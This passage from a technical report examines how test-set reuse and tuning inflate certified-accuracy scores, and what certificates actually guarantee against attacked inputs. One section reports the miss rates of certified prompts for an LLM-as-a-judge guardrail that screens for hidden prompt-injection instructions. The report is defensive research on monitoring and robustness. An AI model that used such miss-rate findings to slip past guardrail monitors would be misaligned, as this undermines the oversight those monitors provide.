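| 100 | 2.0 points | 21 points | 15 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 68 points | 16 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | no guarantee | 17 points |

The Ladder's margin barely grows with the number of models, but it is still far too wide to separate networks that differ by one or two points. In experiments, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step size, releasing a score if a model's improvement over the previous best exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two. Under their majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, the bias stayed within what chance would produce among the same number of random submissions. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, this version produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

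They also suggest that the Ladder may explain why test sets often remain reliable despite heavy use. If researchers respond only when a model clearly beats the previous best, they are in effect running the Ladder. This is plausible for large advances but less so for small ones. A gain of 60 images on CIFAR-10, like LipNeXt's 0.6-point lead over BRONet, would pass the one-standard-error test if the two networks' results differed on fewer than 3,600 images.

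The number of groups also matters. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a Ladder that serves M separate accounts needs a number of test inputs proportional to M, apart from logarithmic factors. Twenty research groups working on CIFAR-10 are like twenty accounts if each tries to beat its own previous best, but closer to one account if they all respond only to the best published result.

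### Why the damage may be smaller

Two papers from 2019 offer other reasons why ordinary reuse may do much less harm than the worst case.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that this bias can be smaller when there are more classes. With two classes, k adaptive submissions on a test set of n inputs can produce a bias of order √(k/n). With m classes, the paper proves that the bias is at most of order √(k/(mn)), apart from logarithmic factors and as long as k is well below n/m. An attacker therefore needs about m times as many submissions to produce the same bias, because a random guess among many classes is usually wrong and its score reveals little about any label. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50,000 images, the paper's best attack gained about 3 percentage points from 5,000 submissions.

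The proof assumes that the attacker starts with no information about which label is correct. A trained network usually narrows the choice to a few labels, so Feldman and colleagues recommend setting n to the number of difficult images and m to the number of plausible labels for them. On CIFAR-10, m is at most ten even without this adjustment.

Having many classes protects certified accuracy even less, because an image either has a certificate or doesn't, however many classes there are. Suppose two networks both have a certified accuracy of 60%, and on 2,000 of the 10,000 test images exactly one of them succeeds. The developer builds 1,000 combined classifiers, each of which randomly chooses which network answers for each image and keeps that choice over the image's whole perturbation set. A majority vote among the combinations with above-average scores raises certified accuracy by about 3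 points on the test set but not on new images. The calculation is the same for ten classes and for a thousand. Nobody would build such a classifier by accident, but the example shows that having many classes does not protect against test-set reuse in general.

Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet networks and counted how often a pair was both right or both wrong on the same image. Pairs did so on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if the networks had made their mistakes independently. When models succeed on nearly the same images, their scores rise and fall together, so testing another one adds little chance of an extreme result.

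If the 100 equally good networks from the first table agreed on 85% of images, the best one's score would average 60.7% instead of 61.2%. Its ordinary interval would contain the true value in about 74% of samples instead of 8%. This agreement removes almost half of the bias in this example, but the interval still misses the true value five times as often as it should.

Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models one can test on 50,000 images while keeping the chance that any score is off by more than one percentage point at or below 5%. For a fixed list of models with 75.6% accuracy, the exact binomial version of the union bound allows 257,397 models, while Hoeffding's inequality would allow only about 550. Taking the 85% agreement into account raises the binomial limit about fourfold. They extend the argument to adaptive reuse, but that version requires similarity among all the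 models the developers might have tried, which nobody can measure directly.

They studied ordinarily trained networks and measured ordinary accuracy. Certified success also depends on the margin, which can vary a lot between networks that label the same images correctly. Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks had nearly identical accuracy but very different shares of provably robust images. Networks may therefore agree less on certified success than on accuracy.

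### Several criteria at once

Papers on robust classifiers typically report ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy at three radii, and different readers care about different numbers. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that having several notions of "best" can undermine the protection that the Ladder provides.

In their model, each classifier has an error rate on each of d criteria. After every submission, a user chooses a set of weights and asks for the lowest weighted error so far. The required test-set size depends on d in the following way, for a fixed accuracy and confidence:

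- If d stays fixed, the required size grows like log k, where k is the number of submissions.
- If d is at least a constant times log k, it grows like √k, as fast as if the evaluator had to answer arbitrary adaptive questions.

Between these cases, the effect of adaptivity grows exponentially with d, because more criteria let many more models set records, and each record provides new information about the test set. With one criterion, the error rate can fall by a margin γ only about 1/γ times. With two criteria, three models could have error rates of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). The second model beats the first by 0.1 when the criteria have equal weights, and the third beats both of the others by at least 0.3 when all the weight is on the second criterion. The √k growth remains even if the evaluator names only an approximately best model and gives no scores.

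Allouah and Duchi also attacked four collections of language-model tests. Much as in the attack described above, they submitted random rules for choosing which of two models answers each question, then took a majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's results on every task unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on all of them. In 95% of trials, the final rule ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. The experiment demonstrates a weakness, but Allouah and Duchi acknowledge that it doesn't show how often the weakness arises in ordinary development.

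The theorem does not carry over directly to tables of certified accuracy. It assumes a hidden random sample, a developer who may follow any strategy and users who may choose any weights. It also covers the worst possible benchmark, on which a model's error rates can take any combination of values. Certified accuracies at several radii are more constrained. An input certified at a large radius is also certified at every smaller one, so certified accuracy can never increase as the radius grows.

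This restriction reduces the number of possible records. Allouah and Duchi bound that number by dividing the range of each criterion into 1 + 1/γ intervals, where γ is the margin and 1/γ is rounded up, and counting the combinations. Four unrestricted criteria with a margin of 0.1 give 11⁴ = 14,641 combinations, but only 1,001 remain if the error rates cannot fall from one column to the next. With 20 columns, the restriction reduces the count from about 7 × 10²⁰ to 30 million. For a fixed margin, the restricted count grows polynomially with the number of radii, not exponentially, so adding radii should not by itself cause the sharp rise in the theorem. Columns for different norms, types of image corruption or data sets are less tightly linked and could come closer to the worst case.

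Most readers also look at one column at a time instead of forming weighted averages. The maximum number of records is then 1 + d⌊1/γ⌋. With a margin of γ = 0.1, this is 41 for d = 4 columns and 11 for a single column. A four-column table is only a modest extension of the single-score problem if researchers respond only to clear records. But the table prints every score of every model, and neither version of the Ladder protects researchers who respond to smaller differences.

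### Fresh data, wider intervals and separate samples

The simplest remedy is a test set that nobody has used for any decision. The ordinary interval for a single model is then valid, however the developers arrived at it. Dwork and colleagues point out that new data is often expensive, and that dividing existing data among m successive tests leaves only 1/m of it for each.

If the developers fixed their list of networks in advance, they can instead score every network on all the data and widen the interval. Suppose they have 10,000 unused images and networks with certified accuracies near 60%. Choosing a network on half of the images and testing it on the other half gives a margin of 1.4 points. Scoring ten networks on all 10,000 images, and widening the interval to account for all ten, gives the same margin. For longer lists, holding back half of the images gives a narrower interval, which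 remains valid even if the developers tuned adaptively on the first half. However, the choice of network is noisier because it uses only half of the images.

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate certification sample to choose instructions for a language model that decides whether to block a text. The aim is to let through as many harmless texts as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a limit. The certificates are confidence limits on an error rate, not proofs about single inputs, but the same selection problem arises.

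They divide each data set into 20% for training, 60% for certification and 20% for a final test. On BIPIA, a collection of documents some of which contain hidden malicious instructions, the certification sample has 903 attacks and 897 harmless texts. Their simpler procedure, CPS, works as follows:

1. Write 20 candidate prompts using only the training data.
2. Count the attacks that each prompt misses in the certification sample, and compute a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on its miss rate with an error probability of 10%/20 = 0.5%.
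3. Keep the prompts whose upper limit is below the target.
4. Among these, choose the one that lets through the most harmless texts in the certification sample.

With probability at least 90%, every prompt that passes step 3 meets the target, so the choice in step 4 cannot invalidate the guarantee. For a target of 10%, a prompt may miss at most 67 of the 903 attacks. A single prompt chosen in advance could miss 78, so considering 20 candidates lowers the limit by 11 attacks, or 1.2 percentage points. Small samples make the requirement much stricter. On Deepset, another data set, only 149 attacks are available for certification, and a prompt may miss at most five. For this target, CPS found no acceptable prompt on Deepset with either of the two language models tested.

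The second procedure, CRISP, writes new prompts in response to earlier certification results. It keeps the guarantee valid with a method called Guess-and-Check. The program first computes an upper limit on the miss rate from the training data. If the certification data supports a lower one, the program reveals only that the guess passed. Otherwise it releases a rounded estimate from the certification data and counts this against a budget, and the search stops when the budget runs out. Like the Ladder, this restricts the information about the sample that reaches the search.

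CRISP found an acceptable prompt in all twelve prompt-injection settings, while CPS found none in four of them. But the adaptive search can lead to a prompt that blocks more harmless texts. On BIPIA, with a 10% target and the older of the two language models, the CRISP prompt let through only 58% of harmless test texts, compared with 84% for CPS. On the final test data, every accepted prompt stayed within its target. Jawad and colleagues repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random splits of BIPIA and again found no violations. These repeats are a weak check of the 90% guarantee because the splits share many examples and the average miss rate was only 9% for a target of 20%.

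Developers of robust classifiers could follow the CPS procedure with networks in place of prompts. They would tune only on training and validation data, fix a short list of networks, and run the certifier on a certification sample they had never used. For 20 networks scoring near 60% on 10,000 images, the one-sided 95% lower limit would be about 1.4 points below the score, compared with 0.8 for a single network. Computing time is a stronger reason to keep the list short. At the 110 seconds per ImageNet image that Cohen and colleagues reported for smoothing, certifying 20 networks on 10,000 images would take one processor about 255 days.

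## What has been found about test-set reuse in robustness research

Theoretical bounds on how much test-set reuse has inflated published scores range from a fraction of a percentage point to tens of points, so they cannot establish the size of the effect. Experimental estimates span a narrower range, but most are for ordinary accuracy and only a few are for certified accuracy.

### A leaderboard with public test images

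RobustBench, the public ranking that Croce and colleagues run, accepts a defence only if a public paper describes it. The developers must also give the organisers the trained network, though they need not publish it, and the organisers then run AutoAttack on it themselves. The organisers may temporarily list a network they have not received, but they mark its result as unverified.

These rules protect the ranking against weak attacks but do not restrict how developers choose hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. The test images are also public. For ImageNet, the organisers drew 5,000 images at random from the validation set and published the list. Developers can therefore run the official evaluation on as many networks as they like and submit the best one.

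Repeated evaluations of the same network agree closely. Four runs of AutoAttack on one ImageNet network with 25.3% accuracy under attack had a standard deviation of 0.01 points. But all four runs used the same 5,000 images, and the sampling margin for new images is about 1.2 points. In 2021, the networks in places 17 to 19 of the main CIFAR-10 ranking differed by at most five images, with scores of 57.14%, 57.14% and 57.09%.

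### Tuning on the test images

Papers on certified training often copy the results of older methods from earlier papers, even when those papers used a different certifier or spent less effort on tuning. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) retrained six such methods with one network design, one certifier and a systematic search over hyperparameters, and in most cases achieved higher certified accuracy than had been published.

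CIFAR-10 has only training and test images, and Mao and colleagues used the test images both to choose hyperparameters in their search and to report results, as was done in the papers they corrected. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, say this seems to be common practice in the field and call it "clearly problematic".

Tuning on the test set can favour lucky training runs as well as networks that happen to suit the test images. Mao and colleagues published enough data to estimate the effect of lucky runs. They used one fixed seed for the search and for their main results, then trained each chosen configuration with three seeds. The main result is higher than the three-seed average in 23 of the 30 combinations of method, data set and radius. On CIFAR-10, the average difference is 0.27 points at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and 0.18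 points at 8/255. If the three runs include the original one, the average difference between the original and the two new runs is 1.5 times as large.

For example, they tried several strengths of a penalty on large weights for the simplest method at radius 2/255. Certified accuracy was 55.45% without the penalty and 55.99% with the best setting, so they kept that setting. Over three seeds, however, it averaged 55.32%, with a standard deviation of 0.68 points. The 55.99% was probably a lucky run, and the penalty may not have helped.

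Earlier papers had a more direct version of this problem. According to Mao and colleagues, those papers reported only the best result from three seeds. The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which adds between 0.1 and 0.6 points given the standard deviations Mao and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The selected network may be better than the other two, but its score overstates what the training method usually achieves.

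### A search with 300 trials

Kaulen and colleagues searched much more widely. They compared four training methods that all use interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP passes lower and upper limits on each neuron's value through the network, which gives a bound on the worst-case loss that is quick to compute but loose.

- IBP training minimises this bound, usually mixed with the ordinary loss.
- CROWN-IBP replaces the limits at the last layer with tighter linear bounds.
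- SABR computes the bound only over a small box around an adversarial example.
- MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the loss under attack and the IBP bound.

For each method and benchmark, they trained 300 networks in three searches of 100 trials, using Bayesian optimisation to choose each new configuration based on earlier scores. The benchmarks included CIFAR-10 at radii 2/255 and 8/255. To save time, they scored each network with fast certifiers during the search and ran α,β-CROWN only on the most promising networks, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

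The search optimized for both ordinary and certified accuracy, which usually conflict. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The undominated networks form the Pareto front. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should compare whole fronts instead of single networks.

The next table compares the certified accuracies from Mao and colleagues' grid search with the highest certified accuracies on the fronts from the Bayesian search. Both searches used the CIFAR-10 test images for tuning.

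| Method | Grid search, 2/255 | Bayesian search, 2/255 | Grid search, 8/255 | Bayesian search, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.99% | 55.99% | 35.28% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11% | 60.94% | 32.59% | 34.78% |
| SABR | 63.61% | 64.49% | 35.34% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41% | 64.61% | 35.41% | 35.74% |

The new CROWN-IBP network is better than the older one. CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy at radius 2/255 rose by 3.8 points, and its ordinary accuracy rose from 67.6% to 76.3%. Luck with the test images cannot explain the certified gain, since the best of 1,000 equally good, independent networks would gain only 1.6 points that way. A perfect certifier could have added at most 0.17 points, because attacks had already broken all but 57.28% of the images on the older network. MTL-IBP's gain of 0.2 points could come from the certifier, the training run or the test images.

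Kaulen and colleagues count a difference as significant if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they found when they retrained networks with three seeds. This threshold is too low for comparing single runs, because with that much variation in each run, a gap would have to exceed about 1.4 points to be significant at the 5% level. The CROWN-IBP gain is larger than that, but the SABR gain is only 0.9 points.

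### Tuning on a fifth of the training data instead

To measure the effect of tuning on the test images, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches but scored the trials on 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, which they held out for validation. They then certified the resulting networks on the test images. The Pareto front from test-set tuning dominated the front from validation tuning for all four methods at radius 2/255, and did so almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations "substantially overestimated performance".

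The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the claimed effect than for its size. The paper only plots the fronts and does not give the differences in percentage points. It also leaves out whether the networks chosen on the validation set were retrained on all 50,000 images. If they were not, they had a fifth less training data than the networks chosen on the test set and would probably have scored lower even if tuning on the test set caused no bias.

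Retraining would remove the difference in data, but part of the gap would then reflect variation between training runs. The networks chosen on the test set were selected partly because their training runs were lucky, whereas the retrained networks would come from new runs. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge this variation as a source of "lucky" configurations on their fronts.

The search used fast certifiers, which complicates the comparison further. Among the ten MTL-IBP networks fully certified at radius 2/255, the rank correlation between the fast and the final certified accuracy was only 0.33. The search therefore had limited ability to favour networks that happened to do well on the test images under the final certifier. This limit did not apply to ordinary accuracy, because the search used the same figure that the paper reports.

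A fairer comparison would take the networks from the validation search, all trained on the same 40,000 images, select one front by validation scores and another by test scores, and fully certify both. Any difference between the two fronts would then come from the selection alone.

### One pool of networks, two ways to choose

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, used this design for ordinary accuracy. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (a simplified set of digit signals) and three language tasks. They used eight network architectures per benchmark and did 30 runs for each. In every run, they drew new training, validation and test sets from a common pool and trained 30 models with random hyperparameters. They then compared the test scores of the model that did best on the validation set and the model that did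 best on the test set.

| Benchmark | Gain from choosing on the test set | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 0.21 to 0.29 points | 48% |
| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 1.76 to 2.54 points | 41% |
| MRPC (recognising paraphrases) | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 1.21 to 1.41 points | 13% |

The ranges cover the eight designs. In almost all the runs with no gain, both rules had selected the same model. The gain was statistically significant for every design on every benchmark, but its size is more informative. Significance was close to inevitable because the gain cannot be negative. The model with the highest test score never does worse on the test set than a model chosen another way.

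On CIFAR-10, the gain from tuning on the test set is small. Fregonara and colleagues emphasise that it is mostly smaller than the variation between runs, and they want researchers to feel free to tune on the test set as long as they say so. The comparison is only partly reassuring, though, because averaging over more runs reduces the variation but not the gain, which always raises the score. A paper that tunes on the test set therefore has an advantage over one that tunes on a validation set, however many runs both average.

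The designs ranked in the same order under both rules on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and one language task, and only two adjacent designs swapped places on each of the other two tasks. These rankings use averages over 30 runs, which makes them much more stable than rankings in most papers. Two of the CIFAR-10 designs kept their order even though they differed by only 0.03 points. With one run of each, and standard deviations near 0.3 points, their order would be nearly random.

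The experiment also has limits that matter for robustness research. It used random search, which does not use earlier scores to choose new configurations, whereas Bayesian optimisation and developers who adjust a design by hand do. Each run tested only 30 configurations, although a follow-up with 100 on MNIST-1D gave similar results. The experiment covers a single search, while many groups have used the CIFAR-10 test images for years.

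### New test images

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues studied the effect of years of test-set reuse by collecting new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2018 and 2019. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could, then tested existing networks on the new images. Ordinary accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the networks' ranking stayed nearly the same.

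They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that overuse of the old ones was not the main cause. If developers had mostly fitted their networks to the old test images, later improvements should have shrunk or vanished on the new ones. Instead, a gain of one point on the old images usually came with a gain of more than one point on the new ones.

Fregonara and colleagues checked their result on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 of these new images. Models chosen on the original test data scored about the same on it as models chosen on validation data, so the small advantage from test-set tuning did not carry over. Choosing models directly on CIFAR-10.1 raised the score by about 0.4 points, more than the gain on the original data. A larger gain is expected with a small sample because chance affects scores more.

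The nearest equivalent for robustness is a test by Croce and colleagues, who found that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.1 correlates strongly with accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. None of these papers certified networks on new test images, so their evidence about certified accuracy is indirect.

Such a test would be feasible. In the experiments of Kaulen and colleagues, certification took an average of 47 seconds per image for MTL-IBP networks at radius 2/255, so certifying the 2,000 images would take about 26 hours per network. The sampling margin for a single score would be about two points, too wide to detect a bias of less than one point. Researchers could get a more precise answer by certifying both test-tuned and validation-tuned networks and comparing how much each group's scores drop, because harder images would lower both groups' scores.

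### Choosing when to stop training

Developers also have to choose a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. This choice matters a great deal for adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that accuracy under attack on the test images peaks partway through training and then falls, even as accuracy under attack on the training images keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting and observed it on four image data sets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

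A paper can make a new method look better by comparing its best checkpoint with the last checkpoint of an older method. Rice and colleagues showed that plain adversarial training, stopped at the right moment, matched the gains of almost all the more recent methods, so much of the apparent progress had come from the choice of checkpoint.

Choosing the checkpoint on the test set adds a second, probably smaller, distortion. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run classify most images identically, so chance can raise the highest score only slightly. A developer can avoid this distortion by choosing on a validation set, which Rice and colleagues found to work nearly as well. Choosing on the test set is also widespread outside robustness research. Fregonara and colleagues point out that PyTorch's official ImageNet example tests the network after each pass through the training data and keeps the best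 checkpoint. It uses the ImageNet validation images, which most papers treat as the test set.

Networks trained for certification can also overfit. Mao and colleagues often saw strong overfitting with the hyperparameters from earlier papers, and countered it by retuning the penalty on large weights. For methods such as MTL-IBP, they also averaged the network's weights over part of the training, which makes the result depend less on any one checkpoint.

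### How far the level of a score may be off

To see how similar certified networks are, Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six networks were both correct and certified on each CIFAR-10 test image. At radius 2/255, all six succeeded on 4,311 images and all six failed on 2,350. The full counts imply that two of these networks both succeed or both fail on 85% of images on average, compared with 52% if their successes were independent. At radius 8/255, the average is 89%.

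The 85% matches what Mania and colleagues found for the ordinary accuracy of ImageNet networks, so the similarity between networks should reduce the bias from choosing the best one about as much here. This may not hold for ordinarily trained networks such as Le and Cao's.

If a developer trained 300 equally good networks that agreed on 85% of the 10,000 test images, the best score would be about 0.8 points too high on average. With 10,000 such networks, the bias would be only about 1.1 points. Adaptive searches could in principle produce a larger bias, but these experiments give no evidence that ordinary tuning produces a bias of many points.

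The highest certified accuracy in the table above, 64.6% for MTL-IBP, came from 300 trials. If this had been the only network, its one-sided 95% lower limit would be 63.8%. The union bound for 300 networks lowers the limit to 62.9%. Although this correction is not strictly valid for an adaptive search, it makes an allowance of one or two percentage points seem sensible when using the score to estimate certified accuracy on new images from the same population.

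### When the order of methods can be trusted

Reusing the test images threatens the ranking of methods less than their absolute scores, provided that all the methods had the same opportunity to benefit. Unequal tuning can distort rankings more. In the grid search, CROWN-IBP was 7.3 points behind MTL-IBP at radius 2/255. The wider search cut the gap to 3.7 points, mostly by finding a much better CROWN-IBP network. Both searches used the same test images, so a fresh test set would not have exposed the problem.

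The agreement between two networks also determines roughly how large an accuracy gap must be to be statistically significant. Two networks that agree on 85% of 10,000 images disagree on about 1,500, so the gap must be about 0.8 points under McNemar's test. At radius 8/255, where networks disagree less often, about 0.7 points is enough. These thresholds apply only to comparisons of two particular networks chosen without using the test images, not to comparisons of training methods.

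On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP beat IBP by at least 7.6 points in both searches. Neither test-set reuse nor an unlucky seed is likely to reverse that. At 8/255, five of the six methods that Mao and colleagues compared have main results within 0.3 points of each other. STAPS, which combines SABR with another training technique, is fifth among them but first when the scores are averaged over three seeds, so the data do not establish any order among the five.

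## From certificates on test inputs to a claim about attacked inputs

The confidence limits in the earlier sections bound how often a classifier will be correct and certified on new, unaltered inputs. But a company that deploys the classifier wants to know how often it will be correct on inputs that an attacker has altered. The company needs four premises to infer the second rate from the first.

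- Before any attack, the clean inputs come from the same population as the test set.
- The attacker takes each clean input as it comes and changes it only within its perturbation set.
- The correct label stays the same throughout that set.
- The system that labels the altered input is the one that the certifier analysed.

If all four hold, accuracy under attack is at least the expected VRA, which is one minus the certified risk. For example, the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier of Cohen and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 61% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. With 95% confidence, it would label at least 60% of attacked images correctly, whatever method the attacker used.

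The next section covers what happens when deployment inputs don't resemble the test set. The other three premises can fail even if they do.

### The theorem and its proof

Mangal and colleagues state the argument as their Theorem 5.3. Let D be the distribution of clean inputs, F the classifier and F* the function that gives every input its correct label. They model an attacker as a rule Adv that assigns to each input x a probability distribution over changes δ with norm at most ε. Drawing x from D and δ from Adv(x) gives a distribution of attacked inputs x + δ. The set Per_ε(D) contains the distributions produced by every possible attacker, including those who know the network's weights and those who randomise.

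The theorem places two conditions on the correct labels. D must be ε-separable, meaning that any two inputs that can occur under D and have different correct labels are at least 2ε apart. The correct label must also be constant within ε of every input that can occur. Then for every D′ in Per_ε(D),

VRA(F, D) ≤ Acc(F, D′),

where Acc is the probability of a correct label. (The printed theorem has a strict inequality, but the proof gives only this weaker one. A classifier that is correct and certified everywhere has 100% on both sides.)

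The proof starts from accuracy under attack and works down to the VRA.

1. Acc(F, D′) is the probability that F(x′) = F*(x′) for an attacked input x′.
2. Every attacked input is a clean input plus a change, so this is the probability that F(x + δ) = F*(x + δ).
3. The correct label is constant within ε, so F*(x + δ) = F*(x), and the event becomes F(x + δ) = F*(x).
4. Replacing the attacker's δ with the worst possible one cannot raise the probability. It is therefore at least the probability that F(x + δ) = F*(x) for every δ of norm at most ε, which is one minus the adversarial risk.
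5. With a sound certifier, the adversarial risk is at most the certified risk, so the probability in step 4 is at least one minus the certified risk, which is VRA(F, D).

The bound is loose at step 4 if the real attacker is weaker than the worst case, and at step 5 if the certifier leaves robust inputs undecided.

The proof does not use separability. For images, label constancy already implies it, because if two inputs with different correct labels were 2ε apart or less, the point midway between them would be within ε of both and would need both labels. Separability does not imply label constancy, because two classes can be far apart in the population even when an altered image that would never occur naturally is only ε away from the original and belongs to a different class.

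Researchers can measure separability on a data set, but label constancy depends on what altered images look like to people. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) computed the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image with another label in four data sets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. Apart from a handful of noisy examples, the classes were separated at commonly used radii. Mangal and colleagues cite this result in support of their assumption, but it supports only the separability part of it, which the proof doesn't need.

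*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) compares two definitions of adversarial risk. "Constant-in-the-ball" risk counts an error when the classifier's output differs from the original label anywhere in the perturbation set. "Exact-in-the-ball" risk counts an error when the output at an altered point differs from the correct label for that point. Certificates bound the constant version, which this report calls adversarial risk. Users care about the exact version, and step 3 of the proof moves from the constant version to the exact one.

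### The same guarantee for nearby populations

The theorem can also be read as a statement about a population shift with no attacker. The Wasserstein-∞ distance between two distributions is the smallest ε for which random inputs from one can be paired with random inputs from the other so that no pair is more than ε apart. Pairing D with another distribution in this way amounts to moving each clean input by at most ε, which is what an attacker's rule does, so Per_ε(D) is the set of all distributions within Wasserstein-∞ distance ε of D.

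Lemma 22 of *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) gives the result for a general loss ℓ:

If an attacker can shift each input z drawn from P by a perturbation w of norm at most ε, the expected worst-case loss of the model f equals the largest expected loss of f over all distributions Q within distance ε of P: E_P[ sup ℓ(f, z + w) over ‖w‖ ≤ ε ] = sup E_Q[ ℓ(f, z′) ].

The left side is the average loss when an attacker makes the worst change to each input, and the right side is the highest average loss under any nearby distribution. Moving every input to its worst point gives a distribution within ε of P whose average loss equals the left side, so the right side is at least as large. Under any nearby Q, each input has a partner from P within ε, and its loss cannot exceed the worst loss around that partner, so the right side is no larger. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction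 and 0 for a right one, and each input keeps its true label when it moves, the left side is the adversarial risk. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves a similar equality and uses it to connect adversarial training with optimisation over sets of distributions.

An expected VRA of 60% therefore means at least 60% accuracy on every population within ε of the original. But this distance requires every input to be paired with a close input from the original population, so replacing one image in a thousand with an unrelated one usually puts the new population far away.

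A weaker guarantee is available when only a bound on the average shift is known. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) shows that if the average shift is at most μ, the risk on the new population is at most the adversarial risk at radius R plus μ/R, for any R. The μ/R term bounds the share of inputs that move further than R.

The ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues with noise level 1.00 illustrates how the choice of R affects the bound. Its certified accuracy is 38% at radius 0.5, 33% at 1.0 and 19% at 2.0. If the average shift is 0.1 and we ignore sampling error, the bound on the risk is 62% + 20% = 82% for R = 0.5, 67% + 10% = 77% for R = 1.0, and 81% + 5% = 86% for R = 2.0. The lowest bound, at R = 1.0, guarantees 23% accuracy. If we knew that no image moved by more than 0.1, the guarantee would be at least 38%, so knowing only the average lowers it by at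 least 15 percentage points.

### When the correct label changes within the radius

If the correct answer changes within the perturbation set, a classifier that gives the same answer throughout the set is wrong somewhere in it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on an MNIST network with 87% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

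Their program took a test image, found the most similar training image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and moved the test image towards it as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an image counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. At radius 0.4, 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones counted as changed. At radius 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%.

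The certified network gave 96% of the program's images at radius 0.4 their original test label, which is consistent with its certificates. Its labels matched the human labels on 63% of those images and on only 12% of the handmade ones. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof behind the 87% figure is correct, but say the network does not have 87% robust accuracy in any useful sense.

The same network shows why separability isn't enough. If two test images with different labels are both classified correctly and certified at radius 0.4, they must be more than 0.8 apart, by the midpoint argument above. The certificates therefore prove that, within 87% of the test set, images with different labels are separated by more than this distance, yet people saw a new digit in most of the handmade images.

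MNIST at a radius of 0.4 is an extreme case, because at 0.5 an attacker could turn every image uniformly grey. CIFAR-10 at the standard ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is a fairer test, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. AutoAttack fooled their best network with altered versions of 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled these versions. The team judged 727 of them invalid, because fewer than two of the four raters had given the original label and no person had given it with high confidence.

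The invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of them, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network, and the rest showed no clear object. So the attack made about 2.8% of test images look like another class. The study is small, and some of the images may have been hard to recognise before the attack. But the attack was designed to fool one network, not people, so a deliberate search for class changes might find more.

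We can repair the guarantee if we know κ, the share of clean inputs whose correct label changes somewhere in the perturbation set. Accuracy under attack is then at least the expected VRA minus κ. For the CC-Dist network of De Palma, with 35% certified accuracy at 8/255, a κ of 7.3% would lower the bound to about 28%. But human studies, like attacks, can show only that the label changes on some images, not that it stays constant on the rest. κ never grows as the radius gets smaller, and label constancy is much easier to believe at 2/255 than at 8/255.

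### Changes outside the perturbation set

Many changes that hardly affect what a person sees are large when measured by a norm. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of moving an image sideways by one pixel, which is a large change in every norm for most images. A white sticker of 5 by 5 pixels on a black part of a CIFAR-10 image changes 75 colour values by the full range, an ℓ2 distance of 8.7. The 61% certified accuracy above is for a radius of 0.25, so it does not cover the sticker.

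Gilmer and colleagues tried two crude attacks on an MNIST network that had resisted every published attack within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Altering only the background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, reduced its accuracy to zero. Drawing random lines across the digit also caused misclassification, after a median of six tries. The network was adversarially trained and had no certificate, but a certificate for radius 0.3 would not have ruled out either attack.

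The norm also matters. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) works out how far a certificate in one norm covers an attacker who works in another. For an input with d values, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 covers a change of up to about 1.15 brightness levels in every value. Changing every value by two levels moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 0.43, which is outside the certified radius.

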